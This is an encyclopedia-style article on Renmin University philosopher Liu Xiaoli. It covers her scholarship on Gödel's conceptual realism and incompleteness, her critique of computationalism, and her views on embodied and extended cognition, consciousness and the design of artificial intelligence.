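# Liu Xiaoli, philosopher of cognitive science at Renmin University of China

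## Education, posts and professional roles

Liu Xiaoli (刘晓力) is a Chinese philosopher at the School of Philosophy of Renmin University of China in Beijing. Liu has written mainly on the logician Kurt Gödel's philosophy of mathematics and on the philosophy of cognitive science, including artificial intelligence.

Philosophers of mathematics ask what numbers, sets and other mathematical objects are, and how people whose experience is finite and physical can know anything about them. Cognitive science is the joint study of mind by psychology, neuroscience, artificial intelligence, linguistics and philosophy. Some definitions add biology and anthropology, including the one in *发展中国风格的认知科学哲学* (2017), a People's Daily essay on developing a Chinese style of philosophy of cognitive science. Philosophers of cognitive science study how this research explains mental processes, whether it can reduce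 them to something simpler, what its theories assume, and what ethical problems its experiments raise. Chinese scholars entered the field in the 1990s. Gödel's philosophy of mathematics is relevant to the field because he held that people have a non-sensory intuition of mathematical concepts, which is a claim about the mind as well as about mathematics.

Much of this work fits within philosophy of science and technology (科学技术哲学), a discipline at Chinese universities that grew out of "dialectics of nature", the Marxist study of nature and natural science named after an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. The discipline covers much of what English-speaking departments call philosophy of science, and many other subjects too. Liu Baojie's *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* traces the technological side of the discipline through seventy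 years, from the time before the field had a name, through a period of translating foreign theory, to about forty years as an established academic subject.

The older name is still in use at Xiamen University, where the philosopher Wang Xiaoyang belongs to the philosophy of science and technology group and offers an introductory course on dialectics of nature. Wang's research interests, as listed in the staff profile *王晓阳*, include mind, metaphysics, language, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Peking University's *Section of Philosophy of Science and Technology* has a professor with a first degree in geology who writes on chaos theory and the culture of natural history. Liu, a specialist on Gödel who also works on cognition, fits within this range of interests.

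### Posts at Renmin

The earliest dated record of Liu's posts comes from a talk Liu gave on 10 December 2010 at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing. According to Tsinghua's notice of the event, *Philosophy of Science and Technology Salon Explores Cognitive Science's Challenge to Philosophy*, the host introduced Liu as a professor and as director of the Institute of Modern Logic and Philosophy of Science and Technology in Renmin's School of Philosophy. Liu works in both fields named in the institute's title, the second of which includes the philosophy of cognitive science.

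The talk was the 98th in Tsinghua's series on the philosophy of science and technology, and Jiang Jingsong chaired it. Liu spoke on extended cognition, the view that tools and surroundings can be parts of a thinking system, and presented it as a challenge from cognitive science to philosophy. Liu also published an article on Gödel that year, so by 2010 Liu's mathematical and cognitive work already overlapped.

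Liu was still at the School of Philosophy in 2019. On 6 January that year, Liu presented the main points of a new paper on Gödel, *哥德尔的概念实在论及其辩护策略*, at the first "Logic and Metaphysics" conference. The journal *Studies in Logic* (逻辑学研究) had received the manuscript three days earlier and printed it in its second issue of the year (Liu 2019). In a footnote, Liu thanks Kang Hongkui, the Chinese translator of a book on Gödel by the logician Hao Wang, for an unpublished analysis of a difficult passage.

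Tsinghua's notice and the author's note to the 2019 paper are very short, and neither covers Liu's education or gives the year Liu arrived at Renmin. There are no confirmed dates for Liu's degrees, for any post before 2010, or for the start and end of the directorship. Liu's teaching, offices in learned societies, editorial work and translations are also unconfirmed.

### The platform for philosophy and cognitive science

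The one grant on record supported Liu's 2019 paper through a Renmin project called the "research platform for philosophy and cognitive science" (哲学与认知科学交叉研究平台). The money came from a special fund for building world-class universities and disciplines at institutions run by China's central government.

Renmin had set up the platform the year before. According to Renmin University of China's *Interdisciplinary Cross-Platform for Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, its purpose is to break down barriers between disciplines and to pool the resources of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It has six research fields:

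- psychology, and the philosophical questions that neuroscience raises
- ethnic psychology and the social and cultural side of cognition
- perception, action and self-consciousness
- experimental philosophy, which brings the methods of the empirical sciences to philosophical questions, together with cognitive science
- the philosophy of psychology and of cognitive science
- artificial intelligence, including its logic, ethics and politics

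Renmin also wants the platform to compare research on cognition in China and in Western countries.

A July 2017 essay in People's Daily helps explain why a Chinese university would want a cross-disciplinary platform. Its author complained that Chinese philosophers of cognitive science mostly followed and translated foreign work, and that they argued from the armchair while the best papers abroad drew on new experiments, some of them done jointly with scientists. Several philosophy departments had founded "cognitive science" institutes or laboratories, but most had staff from a single discipline and could do little. The author proposed that Chinese universities able to support one should build a platform like Harvard's programme on mind, brain and behaviour, which in 1993 brought together more than a hundred scholars from philosophy, psychology, computer science, neurobiology and other fields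 and had its own undergraduate and graduate teaching.

Renmin founded its platform within about a year. The news site Huanqiu, which reposted the essay, identified the author only as a professor at Renmin's School of Philosophy, so the argument was current among Liu's colleagues, but there is no good reason to credit it to Liu. Renmin's description of the platform lists no founder, head or members, and Liu's only confirmed connection with it is the funding of the 2019 paper. None of the platform's six fields is the philosophy of mathematics, but Renmin evidently interpreted its remit broadly enough to fund work on Gödel.

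### Main publications

Four articles can be dated with confidence.

- **2010.** Liu, *Gödel's philosophical program and Husserl's phenomenology*, in *Synthese* 175(1), pages 33–45. Liu asks why Gödel took so strong an interest in the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and why Gödel's plan for an exact philosophy remained unfinished.
- **2019.** Liu, *哥德尔的概念实在论及其辩护策略* ("Gödel's Conceptual Realism and His Three Defense Strategies"), in *Studies in Logic* 12(2), pages 63–75. Liu examines how Gödel defended the view that mathematical objects and concepts exist independently of us.
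- **2020.** *哲学与认知科学交叉融合的途径* ("Approaches to the Interdisciplinary Integration of Philosophy and Cognitive Science"), in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), issue 9, pages 23–47. Liu's subject is how the two disciplines can be brought together.
- **2025.** Liu, *Approaches to the Interdisciplinary Integration of Philosophy and Cognitive Science*, in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* 20(4), pages 456–486. Liu takes up one problem each from psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

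"Liu Xiaoli" is a common name, particularly in roman letters, where several different Chinese names look alike, so these articles could have different authors. There is good evidence that the same Liu wrote the 2010 article and the 2019 paper, which explicitly states Liu's affiliation. The 2010 article appeared in a special issue of *Synthese* on analytic philosophy in China, edited by Bai Tongdong, and the 2019 paper returns to its subject. Both also cite a 2006 article by Kai Hauser on Gödel's turn to phenomenology and misspell his name as "Huaser".

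The author's name is written with the same three Chinese characters in the 2020 article and the 2019 paper. The 2025 article has the same title in English and is probably a version of the 2020 article for foreign readers. Its subject also fits the professor who spoke at Tsinghua, since Liu ends the discussion of artificial intelligence with extended cognitive systems made up of humans and machines. The other papers in the issue, as listed in Beijing Normal University's *Frontiers of Philosophy in China 2025 Vol. 20 No. 4* (2025), are on scientism, big data in social governance, large AI models and Marx's theory of labour, the ethical risks of new technology, and the philosophy of engineering science.

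## Liu's work on Gödel and mathematical knowledge

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931, and Liu's 2019 paper on his philosophy relies on them at several points. Both concern formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems, all specified so exactly that a machine could check any proof. By the first theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some statements about numbers undecided: it contains neither a proof nor a disproof of them. The second theorem is about consistency itself. If a system T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and is effectively axiomatised (a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms), then

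T ⊬ Con(T)

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove", and Con(T) is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when T has no proof of 0 = 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* outlines the proof. Gödel assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers. He then built a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if T has no proof of G". If T proved G, some number would code that proof, and T could verify this and so prove the negation of G as well. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. T is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if Con(T), then G". If T is consistent, then, it cannot prove Con(T), because it would then also prove G.

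### Realism and the problem of knowledge

Gödel said that he had been a conceptual realist since 1925. Liu separates two commitments in this position. The first is that numbers, sets and concepts exist independently, and the second is that mathematical statements have definite truth values even if nobody can yet settle them.

Gödel's standard example of the second commitment was Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot refute the hypothesis (if they are consistent), and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. A formalist, for whom mathematics is the manipulation of symbols under rules, need not ask whether the hypothesis is true. Gödel held that it is still either true or false, and that the axioms describe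 the sets incompletely.

This kind of realism explains why mathematics seems necessary and objective, but it makes mathematical knowledge hard to explain. Abstract objects have no causal effect on the senses, and we cannot experience the completed infinities of set theory. Yet mathematicians know truths about these objects. Liu holds that Gödel had to explain how, and argues that he could not do so with an empiricist theory of knowledge.

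### Three defences

Liu finds three defences of conceptual realism in Gödel's writings. One is the indispensability argument, which philosophers usually credit to W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam. Physics cannot do without mathematics, so whatever confirms our physical theories also supports the mathematical axioms they use. Liu cites Gödel's remark that we could judge an axiom by its success even if we had no intuition of its truth, and that if it succeeded we would have to accept it as we accept a good physical hypothesis. In a footnote, however, Liu says Gödel did not need this argument himself and borrowed it as a "persuasion strategy" for people who were not Platonists.

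The footnote seems right, and Gödel's text gives a further reason for it. Liu's quotation has "[in the natural sciences]" after "success". In the paper Liu is quoting, *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, Gödel mainly meant success within mathematics, such as easier proofs of results already provable without the new axiom. He mentioned physics only as a further possibility. So Gödel believed an axiom's consequences could count in its favour, but the argument from physics is more Quine's than his.

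The next defence is that realism helped Gödel make his discoveries. In 1929 he proved the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that every formula true under all interpretations has a proof. Thoralf Skolem and others had come very close. Gödel later called the theorem an "almost trivial consequence" of what Skolem had published in 1923, and attributed the failure to draw it to "blindness (or prejudice, or whatever you may call it)". Logicians of the 1920s distrusted infinitary reasoning about formal systems. Liu writes that Gödel, unlike them, was willing to use the infinity lemma, the axiom of choice and the law of excluded middle over infinite domains.

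The incompleteness theorems have a similar history. Gödel was trying to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, by reducing it to arithmetic. For this he needed the notion of arithmetical truth, and he found that arithmetic cannot define it. But arithmetic can define provability in a given system, because provability is a combinatorial property of sentences. Truth and provability therefore cannot coincide, and some truths must be unprovable. Gödel said that an objective notion of mathematical truth had guided him, at a time when many logicians thought the notion meaningless.

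This story comes largely from what Gödel told Hao Wang decades later, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his letters to Paul Bernays and Ernst Zermelo at the time describe essentially the same path to incompleteness. The story is good evidence about how he worked but much weaker evidence for realism, since a false belief can also lead someone to a true theorem. Realism may have helped Gödel find his proof of the first theorem, but the proof does not depend on it. He pointed out that the proof was constructive and that an intuitionist, who rejects realism, could accept it.

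The remaining defence, mathematical intuition, is the one readers have disputed most. Gödel held that we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". In Gödel's writings, Liu distinguishes intuition *of* an object or concept from intuition *that* a proposition holds, for example that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value. Gödel wanted the first to lead to the second, so that by grasping the concept of a set we come to see which axioms are true of sets. Liu insists that this is rational insight into why something must be so, not a feeling or a mystical experience, and therefore treats it as the basis of the strongest defence.

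### The argument against Carnap

The case for intuition is clearest in *Is Mathematics Syntax of Language?*, a paper that Gödel worked on from 1953 to 1959 and never published. In it he argued against Rudolf Carnap, who held in the 1930s that mathematics has no content or objects of its own. On Carnap's view, theorems follow from conventions about how symbols are used, much as "no bachelor is married" follows from a convention about a word. Liu sets out Gödel's reply in three steps.

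1. Conventions that are supposed to replace mathematics must be consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the system they define cannot prove that they are. So there is some mathematics that the rules do not capture.
2. The axioms used in the reduction already have content. Finite conventions about combinations of symbols cannot replace that content, because it involves abstract concepts and infinitary methods. The senses do not supply these concepts, so grasping them takes intuition.
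3. Carnap could call mathematics empty only because he assumed that all content is physical fact. Mathematics adds no new physical properties to the laws of nature. It adds concepts that apply to physical things, and relations between those concepts.

Gödel demanded consistency in the first step because every sentence follows from a contradiction. Inconsistent conventions would imply false sentences about the physical world, so they would hardly be free of content. To be entitled to call the rules mere conventions, Carnap would need to know that they are consistent, but T cannot prove its own consistency, Con(T).

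Carnap could reply that a stronger system can prove Con(T), and adopt that system's rules as further conventions. But the theorem also applies to the stronger system, so the same problem arises there. A bolder reply is to reject the demand for a consistency proof, use the chosen rules, and change them if a contradiction turns up. The incompleteness theorem does not rule this out. It is a much more serious problem for someone who wants a guarantee that mathematics is empty of content than for someone willing to take the risk.

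In the second step, Liu argues that the consistency of classical theories cannot be proved without abstract concepts, and cites the work of Gerhard Gentzen and Wilhelm Ackermann on arithmetic, which went beyond finite combinatorial methods. This is well supported. But Liu also writes that nobody can yet prove the consistency of these theories without accepting standard set theory, or set theory with additional axioms of infinity. This is too strong for arithmetic. In 1958 Gödel published a consistency proof for arithmetic that used computable functions of higher types, which are abstract but require far less than set theory. The argument shows that mathematicians need some abstract concepts, but Gödel needed more than the consistency of arithmetic to defend realism about the whole universe of sets.

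Gödel was not satisfied with the paper either. Ni Liangkang reports in *The Mind's Eye* that Gödel told Hao Wang he had proved that mathematics is not syntax but had said little about what it is. Liu likewise thinks Gödel withheld the paper because he knew the foundations of his own realism were not secure.

### Intuition beyond Kant, Hilbert and Brouwer

Liu carefully distinguishes Gödel from several earlier thinkers who also based mathematics on intuition. Immanuel Kant limited intuition to what appears in space and time, which Gödel called "concrete intuition". David Hilbert relied on something similar in his plan for securing mathematics. He wanted to prove the consistency of all classical mathematics by reasoning only about finite arrangements of symbols, without considering their meaning.

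The second incompleteness theorem is the usual reason for thinking that Hilbert's program failed. If arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, the weaker methods that Hilbert allowed presumably cannot prove it either. Some philosophers still dispute this. Chen Long, in *Whether Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Defeats Hilbert's Program?*, distinguishes three interpretations of the program and concludes that the unprovability of consistency defeats it when it is read as a specific thesis about knowledge. Gödel himself thought that Hilbert had required mathematical objects to be both constructed and concrete, and that a consistency proof for arithmetic has to drop the second requirement.

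L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, based mathematics on our awareness of time and accepted only objects that a mathematician could construct. According to Liu, Gödel considered this a narrow form of abstract intuition because it never goes beyond countable infinity, the size of the set of whole numbers. Liu adds that Brouwer never used "intuition" to mean insight into evident truth.

The case against Brouwer is weaker than the case against Hilbert. In 1933 Gödel showed how to translate classical arithmetic into intuitionistic arithmetic, so anyone convinced that intuitionistic arithmetic is consistent has reason to accept classical arithmetic. In arithmetic, therefore, an intuitionist can do much of what Gödel wanted. Gödel's stronger intuition becomes necessary in set theory, where he hoped to find new axioms that would decide the continuum hypothesis. But set theory is also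 where a sceptic is least likely to grant that people have such an intuition.

### Why Gödel turned to Husserl

Gödel began to study Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, around 1959, the year he gave up the paper on Carnap. Phenomenologists describe how things are given to consciousness. Husserl held that people can directly grasp essences as well as individual things, and that a judgement is evident when we experience its truth. In a lecture he wrote around 1961 but never gave, Gödel recommended phenomenology as a method for clarifying basic concepts. We attend to our own acts in using a concept, and so come to understand it better or notice a concept we had missed.

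Gödel's readers explain his turn to phenomenology in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Turn to Phenomenology*, his realism and his rationalism had come into conflict. As a rationalist, he wanted something like a proof of realism. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture he said such a proof would have to refute every alternative and then show that there were no others, which he could not do. Ni thinks Gödel hoped to find in Husserl the positive account missing from the Carnap paper. Ni sees Husserl as only a companion to Gödel on realism, but as a teacher as well on intuition.

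Liu emphasises Gödel's larger ambition to turn philosophy into an exact science with its own axioms. A philosopher would first identify the primitive concepts of metaphysics, then perceive them clearly enough to find the right axioms, and finally derive a system, which Gödel expected to resemble Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's theory of monads. His candidates for primitive concepts included cause, will, force, enjoyment, God, time and space. Phenomenology appealed to him because it seemed to offer a method for clarifying vague concepts. Liu notes that Gödel made little progress. He carried out hardly any phenomenological analyses and did not expect the programme to succeed soon.

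In the 2010 *Synthese* article, Liu wrote that there was not yet sufficient evidence that Gödel's ideas descended directly from Husserl's. Liu claimed only that their ideas were similar, which might explain Gödel's interest in Husserl. Liu is similarly cautious in the 2019 paper, writing of "resonance" between the two.

This is a sensible position. Gödel said he was already a realist more than thirty years before he took up Husserl, and he had argued for intuition against Carnap throughout the 1950s. He marked up his copies of Husserl and filled inserted pages with shorthand notes, and Tieszen's *Gödel's Path from the Incompleteness Theorems (1931) To Phenomenology (1961)* (1998) records that he recommended the sixth of Husserl's *Logical Investigations* in the 1960s. This is good evidence that he studied Husserl closely, but he could have reached similar views before he did so. Husserl's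 influence is most likely in the discussion of intuition that Gödel added to the Cantor paper for its 1964 edition, because he wrote it after he had begun reading Husserl.

### The "second kind of data"

Liu's verdict depends on a passage in that same discussion. Gödel observed that our idea of a physical object includes more than sensations. For instance, we think of a single object that has many properties, and that unity is not itself a colour or a sound. He also held that thinking can only reproduce and combine the elements it has received, so something besides sensation must be given to us. Liu calls this the "second kind of data". Gödel thought it was closely related to whatever underlies mathematics.

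Kant would have agreed that experience contains such elements, but he attributed them to the structure of the human mind. Gödel replied that they "may represent an aspect of objective reality", and that they may be present in us because of a relationship with reality that does not involve the senses.

Liu objects that Gödel never described these data directly or explained how they relate to mathematical intuition. On Gödel's behalf, Liu suggests that our intuition seems to have expanded as mathematics has expanded and recovered from its crises. If minds cannot create new elements, we must be noticing more and more of what is given. But this does not explain the relationship between mind and abstract reality, which was the original problem. Liu concludes that Gödel did not solve it, and leaves for a further paper the question of what Husserl's account of the given could add.

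The verdict is fair to what Gödel wrote. He said only that the data *may* be objective, and had no argument that excludes Kant's alternative. Carnap or Brouwer would have denied even the premise that minds cannot create new elements.

Other philosophers have been more hopeful about repairing the theory. Hauser (2006), in *Gödel's Program revisited, Part I*, uses phenomenology to interpret Gödel's realism in a way that allows a defensible account of knowledge. Tieszen (2011) develops a "constituted platonism" in which rational intuition is central. Elsby and Buldt (2019), in *Gödel – Husserl – Platonism*, think Gödel's and Husserl's views would have fit together well if Gödel had accepted some qualifications to his Platonism.

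The most detailed recent attempt in Chinese is Wang Zhifei's *Husserl's Manifold Theory and Gödel's Program* (2026). Wang Zhifei begins with the search for new axioms, and reads Gödel's plan for extending set theory as a case of Husserl's aim that systems of axioms should describe their objects as fully as possible. On the problem of knowledge, Wang Zhifei appeals to constitution, Husserl's term for the activity through which consciousness comes to have meaningful objects. Unlike a physical object, which appears at a particular time, a mathematical object appears as the same at every time and as located nowhere, and this is how we recognise it as mathematical. Gödel told Hao Wang that the question of how we form mathematical objects out of what is given calls for a phenomenological analysis.

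This partly supplies what Liu found missing, because it describes how mathematical objects are given, but it does not show that they exist independently of us. Something could appear timeless and still be a product of the mind. Wang Zhifei answers that Husserl's idealism and Gödel's realism are not really opposed, since both treat ideal objects as objective and reject nominalism, the view that there are no abstract objects. A reader who accepts this can regard Liu's objection as answered, but only with a weaker notion of independence than the one Gödel started with. Elsby and Buldt's "qualifications" suggest a similar weakening. Liu's objection still holds against the unqualified version of Gödel's realism.

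### Minds and machines

Gödel shared Leibniz's confidence that there are systematic methods for solving all problems. Leibniz had hoped for a universal algorithm that would settle disputes by calculation. According to Liu, the incompleteness theorems convinced Gödel that no general method for solving every kind of problem could be mechanical. He remained optimistic, but turned from algorithms to the analysis of concepts and the search for ever stronger axioms of infinity.

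Gödel's theorems show that no single formal system settles every arithmetical question, but perhaps people cannot settle every question either, so it does not follow that human minds are more powerful than machines. As Bo Mou (2023) explains in *关于心灵、机器与真理的模态论证*, a paper on modal arguments about minds, machines and truth, Gödel thought he could infer only that either the mind is not mechanisable or there are mathematical propositions that people can never decide. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose went further and claimed that the theorems establish the first alternative.

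Gödel gets from the weaker claim to the stronger one through his optimism that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem. If he is right, the second alternative is false and the mind is not a machine. But his optimism is a philosophical conviction that no theorem supports. Bo Mou examines two attempts by Johannes Stern to prove the stronger claim with newer theories of truth and finds that both fail because nobody has made the notion of what an idealised human mind could prove clear enough.

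Gödel thought that concepts of this sort could become clear, and his best example was the concept of a machine. Before the 1930s mathematicians had only a rough idea of a mechanical procedure. In 1936 Alan Turing analysed it as what a simple device can do by reading and writing symbols one at a time on a tape. Liu explains that, in Gödel's view, the sharp concept had been there all along, and Turing found the angle from which people could see it rather than inventing a replacement for the vague one. Liu adds that Gödel meant "seeing" as an analogy for a conscious activity of reason.

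The example is strong because other logicians had arrived at definitions that looked quite different but picked out exactly the same procedures. One would expect this if they were all describing one thing, although a sceptic could reply that they had all started from the same human practice of calculating by rule. Turing's analysis also made the incompleteness theorems more precise. It gave "effectively axiomatised" an exact meaning, so the theorems could be stated for every formal system, not only the one Gödel had used in 1931.

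## Liu's work on cognition, consciousness and artificial intelligence

Turing's analysis of mechanical procedures, which Gödel admired, also gave early cognitive scientists a model of thought. Turing's device handles symbols by rule, without understanding them. Computationalism is the view that brains do something similar, so that thinking is a kind of computation. Liu argued against this view in 2003, lectured on extended cognition in 2010, and later wrote a long article on what philosophy and cognitive science can contribute to each other.

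### Computationalism and Liu's 2003 critique

Ren Xiaoming and Hu Baoshan (2007), in *为认知科学的计算主义纲领辩*, defend computationalism by drawing on the work of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Pylyshyn was puzzled that we can explain why someone ran out of a building by saying that they believed there was a fire and wanted to live, when there may be no fire and only physical events in the brain can move their legs. He saw a possible answer in computers. A computer's physical states encode symbols that stand for things, and it moves from one state to the next in a way that fits what the symbols mean. Pylyshyn thought that brains encode beliefs and goals in much the same way.

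He separated processes that use representations from what he called the functional architecture, the basic operations that the brain provides, much as a programming language provides operations to a program. His test was whether beliefs and goals can alter how a function works. A knee reflex stays the same whatever the person believes, so it could belong to the architecture. Running from a fire alarm could not, because people who think it is a drill may stay at their desks.

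Pylyshyn also wanted more from a model than correct answers. Two programs can multiply correctly by different methods, so he compared how the time and memory they needed changed with the input. A model can be compared with people in the same way. If it is slow on the same problems as people, that is some evidence that both use the same method.

Ren and Hu name Liu as the representative Chinese critic of this programme and respond to the criticism. They quote *计算主义质疑* ("Questioning Computationalism"), which Liu published in *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究) in 2003, issue 4, pages 88–94. Its author's name is written with the same three characters as on the later papers.

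According to Ren and Hu, Liu found three limits in artificial intelligence built on computationalism. First, people solve practical problems with a large amount of background knowledge that depends on their culture, and nobody can list everything a given problem requires. Liu argued that symbolic reasoning cannot supply most of this knowledge, even in expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in one narrow field. Second, the brain's complexity makes the mind very hard to simulate. Third, machines are limited in their ability to adapt, learn by themselves and deal with their surroundings. Liu added that consciousness has features, including being about things and referring to itself, that plainly go beyond logic and algorithms.

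Ren and Hu accept that the programme has these limits and that computationalists have avoided the difficult questions about consciousness and emotion. Their defence is that computationalism turned the mind into a subject for exact science, and that newer methods such as genetic algorithms and artificial life may take it further.

They could have defended it more strongly. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini sorts the objections into two kinds: those claiming that computation is not enough for some mental phenomenon, and those claiming that brains have some feature that computing systems cannot have. Liu's point about background knowledge is of the first kind, but it counts mainly against programs that reason from statements written by hand. Today's language models are also computer programs, and they pick up a great deal of background knowledge from text without anyone listing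 it. Learning systems have similarly weakened the case for the last of Liu's three limits. The brain's complexity does not settle the matter either, because an extremely complicated process can still be computable.

Consciousness is the most serious difficulty on Liu's list. But the passages that Ren and Hu quote contain no argument that no algorithm can capture it, and Gödel's theorems do not provide one.

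### Embodied and extended cognition

Other critics complained that computationalists had ignored the body. Li (2008), in *Cognitive Revolution and Second-Generation Cognitive Science*, puts both symbolic and neural-network models in the first generation of cognitive science, because both treat the mind as if it had no body. Second-generation researchers study thinking as something a body does in a particular situation. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that the ball seems to keep rising at a steady speed.

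Supporters of extended cognition go further and hold that cognitive processes themselves reach outside the head (Drayson, *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, 2010). Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the idea famous in their 1998 paper *The extended mind* (reprinted in a 2010 collection). Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Liu's 2010 talk was on this subject, and its title in Tsinghua University's notice included "Theory of the Extended Mind".

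Many philosophers think the notebook is just a tool. Tang Xiaoyi's *On the Mind Extended* (2011) examines the criticisms by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa and the replies by Clark and others. In *Cognitive extension* (2010), Walter argues that comparing the notebook's role with that of memory cannot settle the dispute. The notebook qualifies if we describe memory loosely, as storing information and making it available, but not if we include the errors and delays typical of human recall. To choose between these descriptions, we already need to know what makes a process cognitive, and Walter holds that defenders of extension must first provide this "mark of the cognitive". This is also a serious objection to Liu, whose proposal about moral agents depends on cognitive systems that include machines.

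### The 2025 article and the problem of representation

Liu makes that proposal in the 2025 article, working within a "broadly construed" theory of embodied cognition. Liu argues that, under certain conditions, philosophers and cognitive scientists challenge and advance each other's work.

The ideas are probably older than the English text, since a Chinese article with the same title appeared in 2020. *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* also printed the English text under the heading "Extension", apart from the issue's research articles. It is therefore safer to date Liu's views on artificial intelligence to 2020, two years before ChatGPT, than to read them as a response to chatbots, though Liu may have revised them for the English version.

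In psychology, Liu studies the form of mental representations. Propositional representations, like sentences, have contents such as *the cup is to the left of the plate* and can be true or false. They suit language and reasoning, but it is much less clear how they guide hand movements, and some supporters of embodied cognition have concluded that skilled action often needs no representations at all. Liu takes a middle position, keeping propositional representations but treating "body-based perceptual representations" as primary because they causally explain thought and action at the most basic level.

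In a simple case like picking up the cup, the fingers open to roughly the right width before they touch it, and how far the arm must stretch depends on its length and where the body is. A perceptual state that registers the cup as within reach and narrower than the hand can guide this movement directly. The proposition that the cup is eight centimetres wide can guide it only after something converts centimetres into finger movements.

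Several Chinese researchers have looked for similar compromises. In *Embodiment and Tacit Representation*, He (2018) argues that artificial intelligence is in difficulty because its programs lack information about the body, not because they use computation and representation, and proposes adding "tacit representations" that carry practical know-how. Dong Da and Chen Wei (2022), in *预测加工*, prefer predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it, as computational theorists would expect, or the body can act to make it come true, which gives action the importance that embodied theorists want.

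The experimental support for embodiment is mixed. One famous study reported that people who had just held a hot drink judged a stranger to be warmer in character, but larger replications did not find the effect. Liu Chuanjun and Liao Jiangqun (2018), two psychologists at Tsinghua, discuss such failures in *An analytical approach to understanding and solving the replication crisis of the embodiment effect*. They suggest that experimenters should specify the level at which an effect arises, how strong a form of embodiment it requires, the direction in which it runs, and whether the task involves things that are actually present. This is good advice if researchers follow it before they collect data, because afterwards they could too easily explain away any failure as the wrong level or the wrong task.

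Failed studies of hot drinks only slightly weaken Liu's claim about perception and movement. They more seriously weaken the further idea that bodily states shape abstract thought, and mathematics is a difficult case for that idea. Liu reads Gödel as holding that the senses do not supply the concepts of set theory. If perceptual representations come first, someone has to explain how people get from them to infinite sets. Liu can say that mathematicians use propositional representations, but that does not explain where the concepts in those propositions come from.

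### Consciousness from the inside and the outside

Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness in 1995. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* explains, he compared consciousness with things that science has explained by finding what plays a certain role. A gene is, by definition, the unit of hereditary transmission. Biologists discovered that regions of DNA are that unit, so genes are regions of DNA. According to Chalmers, this kind of argument fails for consciousness at the first step, because no description of a role captures what experience is. A full description of what pain does, for example, would still leave open why it hurts.

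He supported this with "zombies", imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but have no experience. If being conscious were just a matter of playing a role, we could not conceive of such creatures.

Liu holds that the viable way to solve the hard problem is a "synthetic study" of first-person and third-person perspectives. An experiment on binocular rivalry illustrates what each can contribute. A psychologist shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. Most people see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures never change. They press a button at each switch while a scanner records their brain activity. The psychologist could not tell from the scans alone what anyone saw, but comparing them with the button presses helps to separate brain activity that changes with the experience from activity that merely follows the pictures.

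Ni Liangkang takes a similar view of the division of labour in *"Pure Consciousness" Research and Its "Hard Problem" and "Easy Problem"* (2023), which describes neuroscience, information science and the phenomenology of consciousness as three disciplines that cooperate but cannot replace one another. Ni also uses Chalmers's terms differently, applying them within phenomenology. There, the easy problem concerns the objects of consciousness and the hard problem concerns its acts, which are difficult to study because they continually arise, change and vanish.

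Combining the two perspectives would produce much better correlations, but correlations alone are not an explanation. Even if researchers knew exactly which brain activity accompanies seeing a face, Chalmers could still ask why that activity comes with any experience. An embodied theory does not obviously help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes embodied theories of consciousness as broadly functionalist, since their supporters hold that processes spanning brain, body and surroundings are conscious because they play the right role. Including the body expands that role, but a philosophical zombie could also have a body and fill the role without any experience.

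For now, a combined method is better suited to mapping consciousness than to solving the hard problem. Liu could reply that the question will seem less pressing once we know much more about how experience and brain activity vary together. That has happened with other mysteries and may happen here, but it is a prediction about future science.

Scientists can also cause confusion when they mix the two perspectives in one vocabulary. You Yang and Guo Yu (2025), in *认知神经科学的语言困境及其哲学出路*, find that neuroscientists combine everyday and technical language in ways that produce meaningless questions and stretched metaphors. For example, "the visual cortex recognises a face" can mislead because recognising is something a person does. You and Guo consider three remedies: rules for translating between everyday and scientific language, continual revision of terms in light of new facts, and, most radically,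 an artificial language for the whole field. Translation rules alone would help Liu's project, because a researcher could report "the participant saw a face" and "activity rose in this area" as separate findings and then argue openly for a connection between them.

### Machines and moral agents

Liu wants to combine the top-down and bottom-up approaches to artificial intelligence in a "cognitive architecture of mind", where an architecture is the lasting organisation of a system's perception, memory, reasoning and control. Researchers have long used both approaches. Working top-down, they divide a complicated task into smaller ones and write the necessary knowledge into the program. This succeeded in chess, but human expertise proved much harder to write down than they had expected, and early robots had trouble even with toy blocks. Working bottom-up, they start with simple behaviours, or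 with a system that learns from examples, and let more complicated abilities develop.

A top-down rule might forbid a hospital's AI system to disclose a patient's diagnosis, while the system might learn bottom-up, from past cases, how doctors speak to frightened relatives. Each method makes up for a weakness in the other, since nobody can write a rule for every case and a system can learn bad habits from its examples. But the two can conflict, for example when an unconscious patient's sister asks for the diagnosis and the past cases support telling her. Always following the rule would make learning no help in the cases where judgement matters most, but the rule guarantees nothing if learned judgement can override it. One option is to let a person decide.

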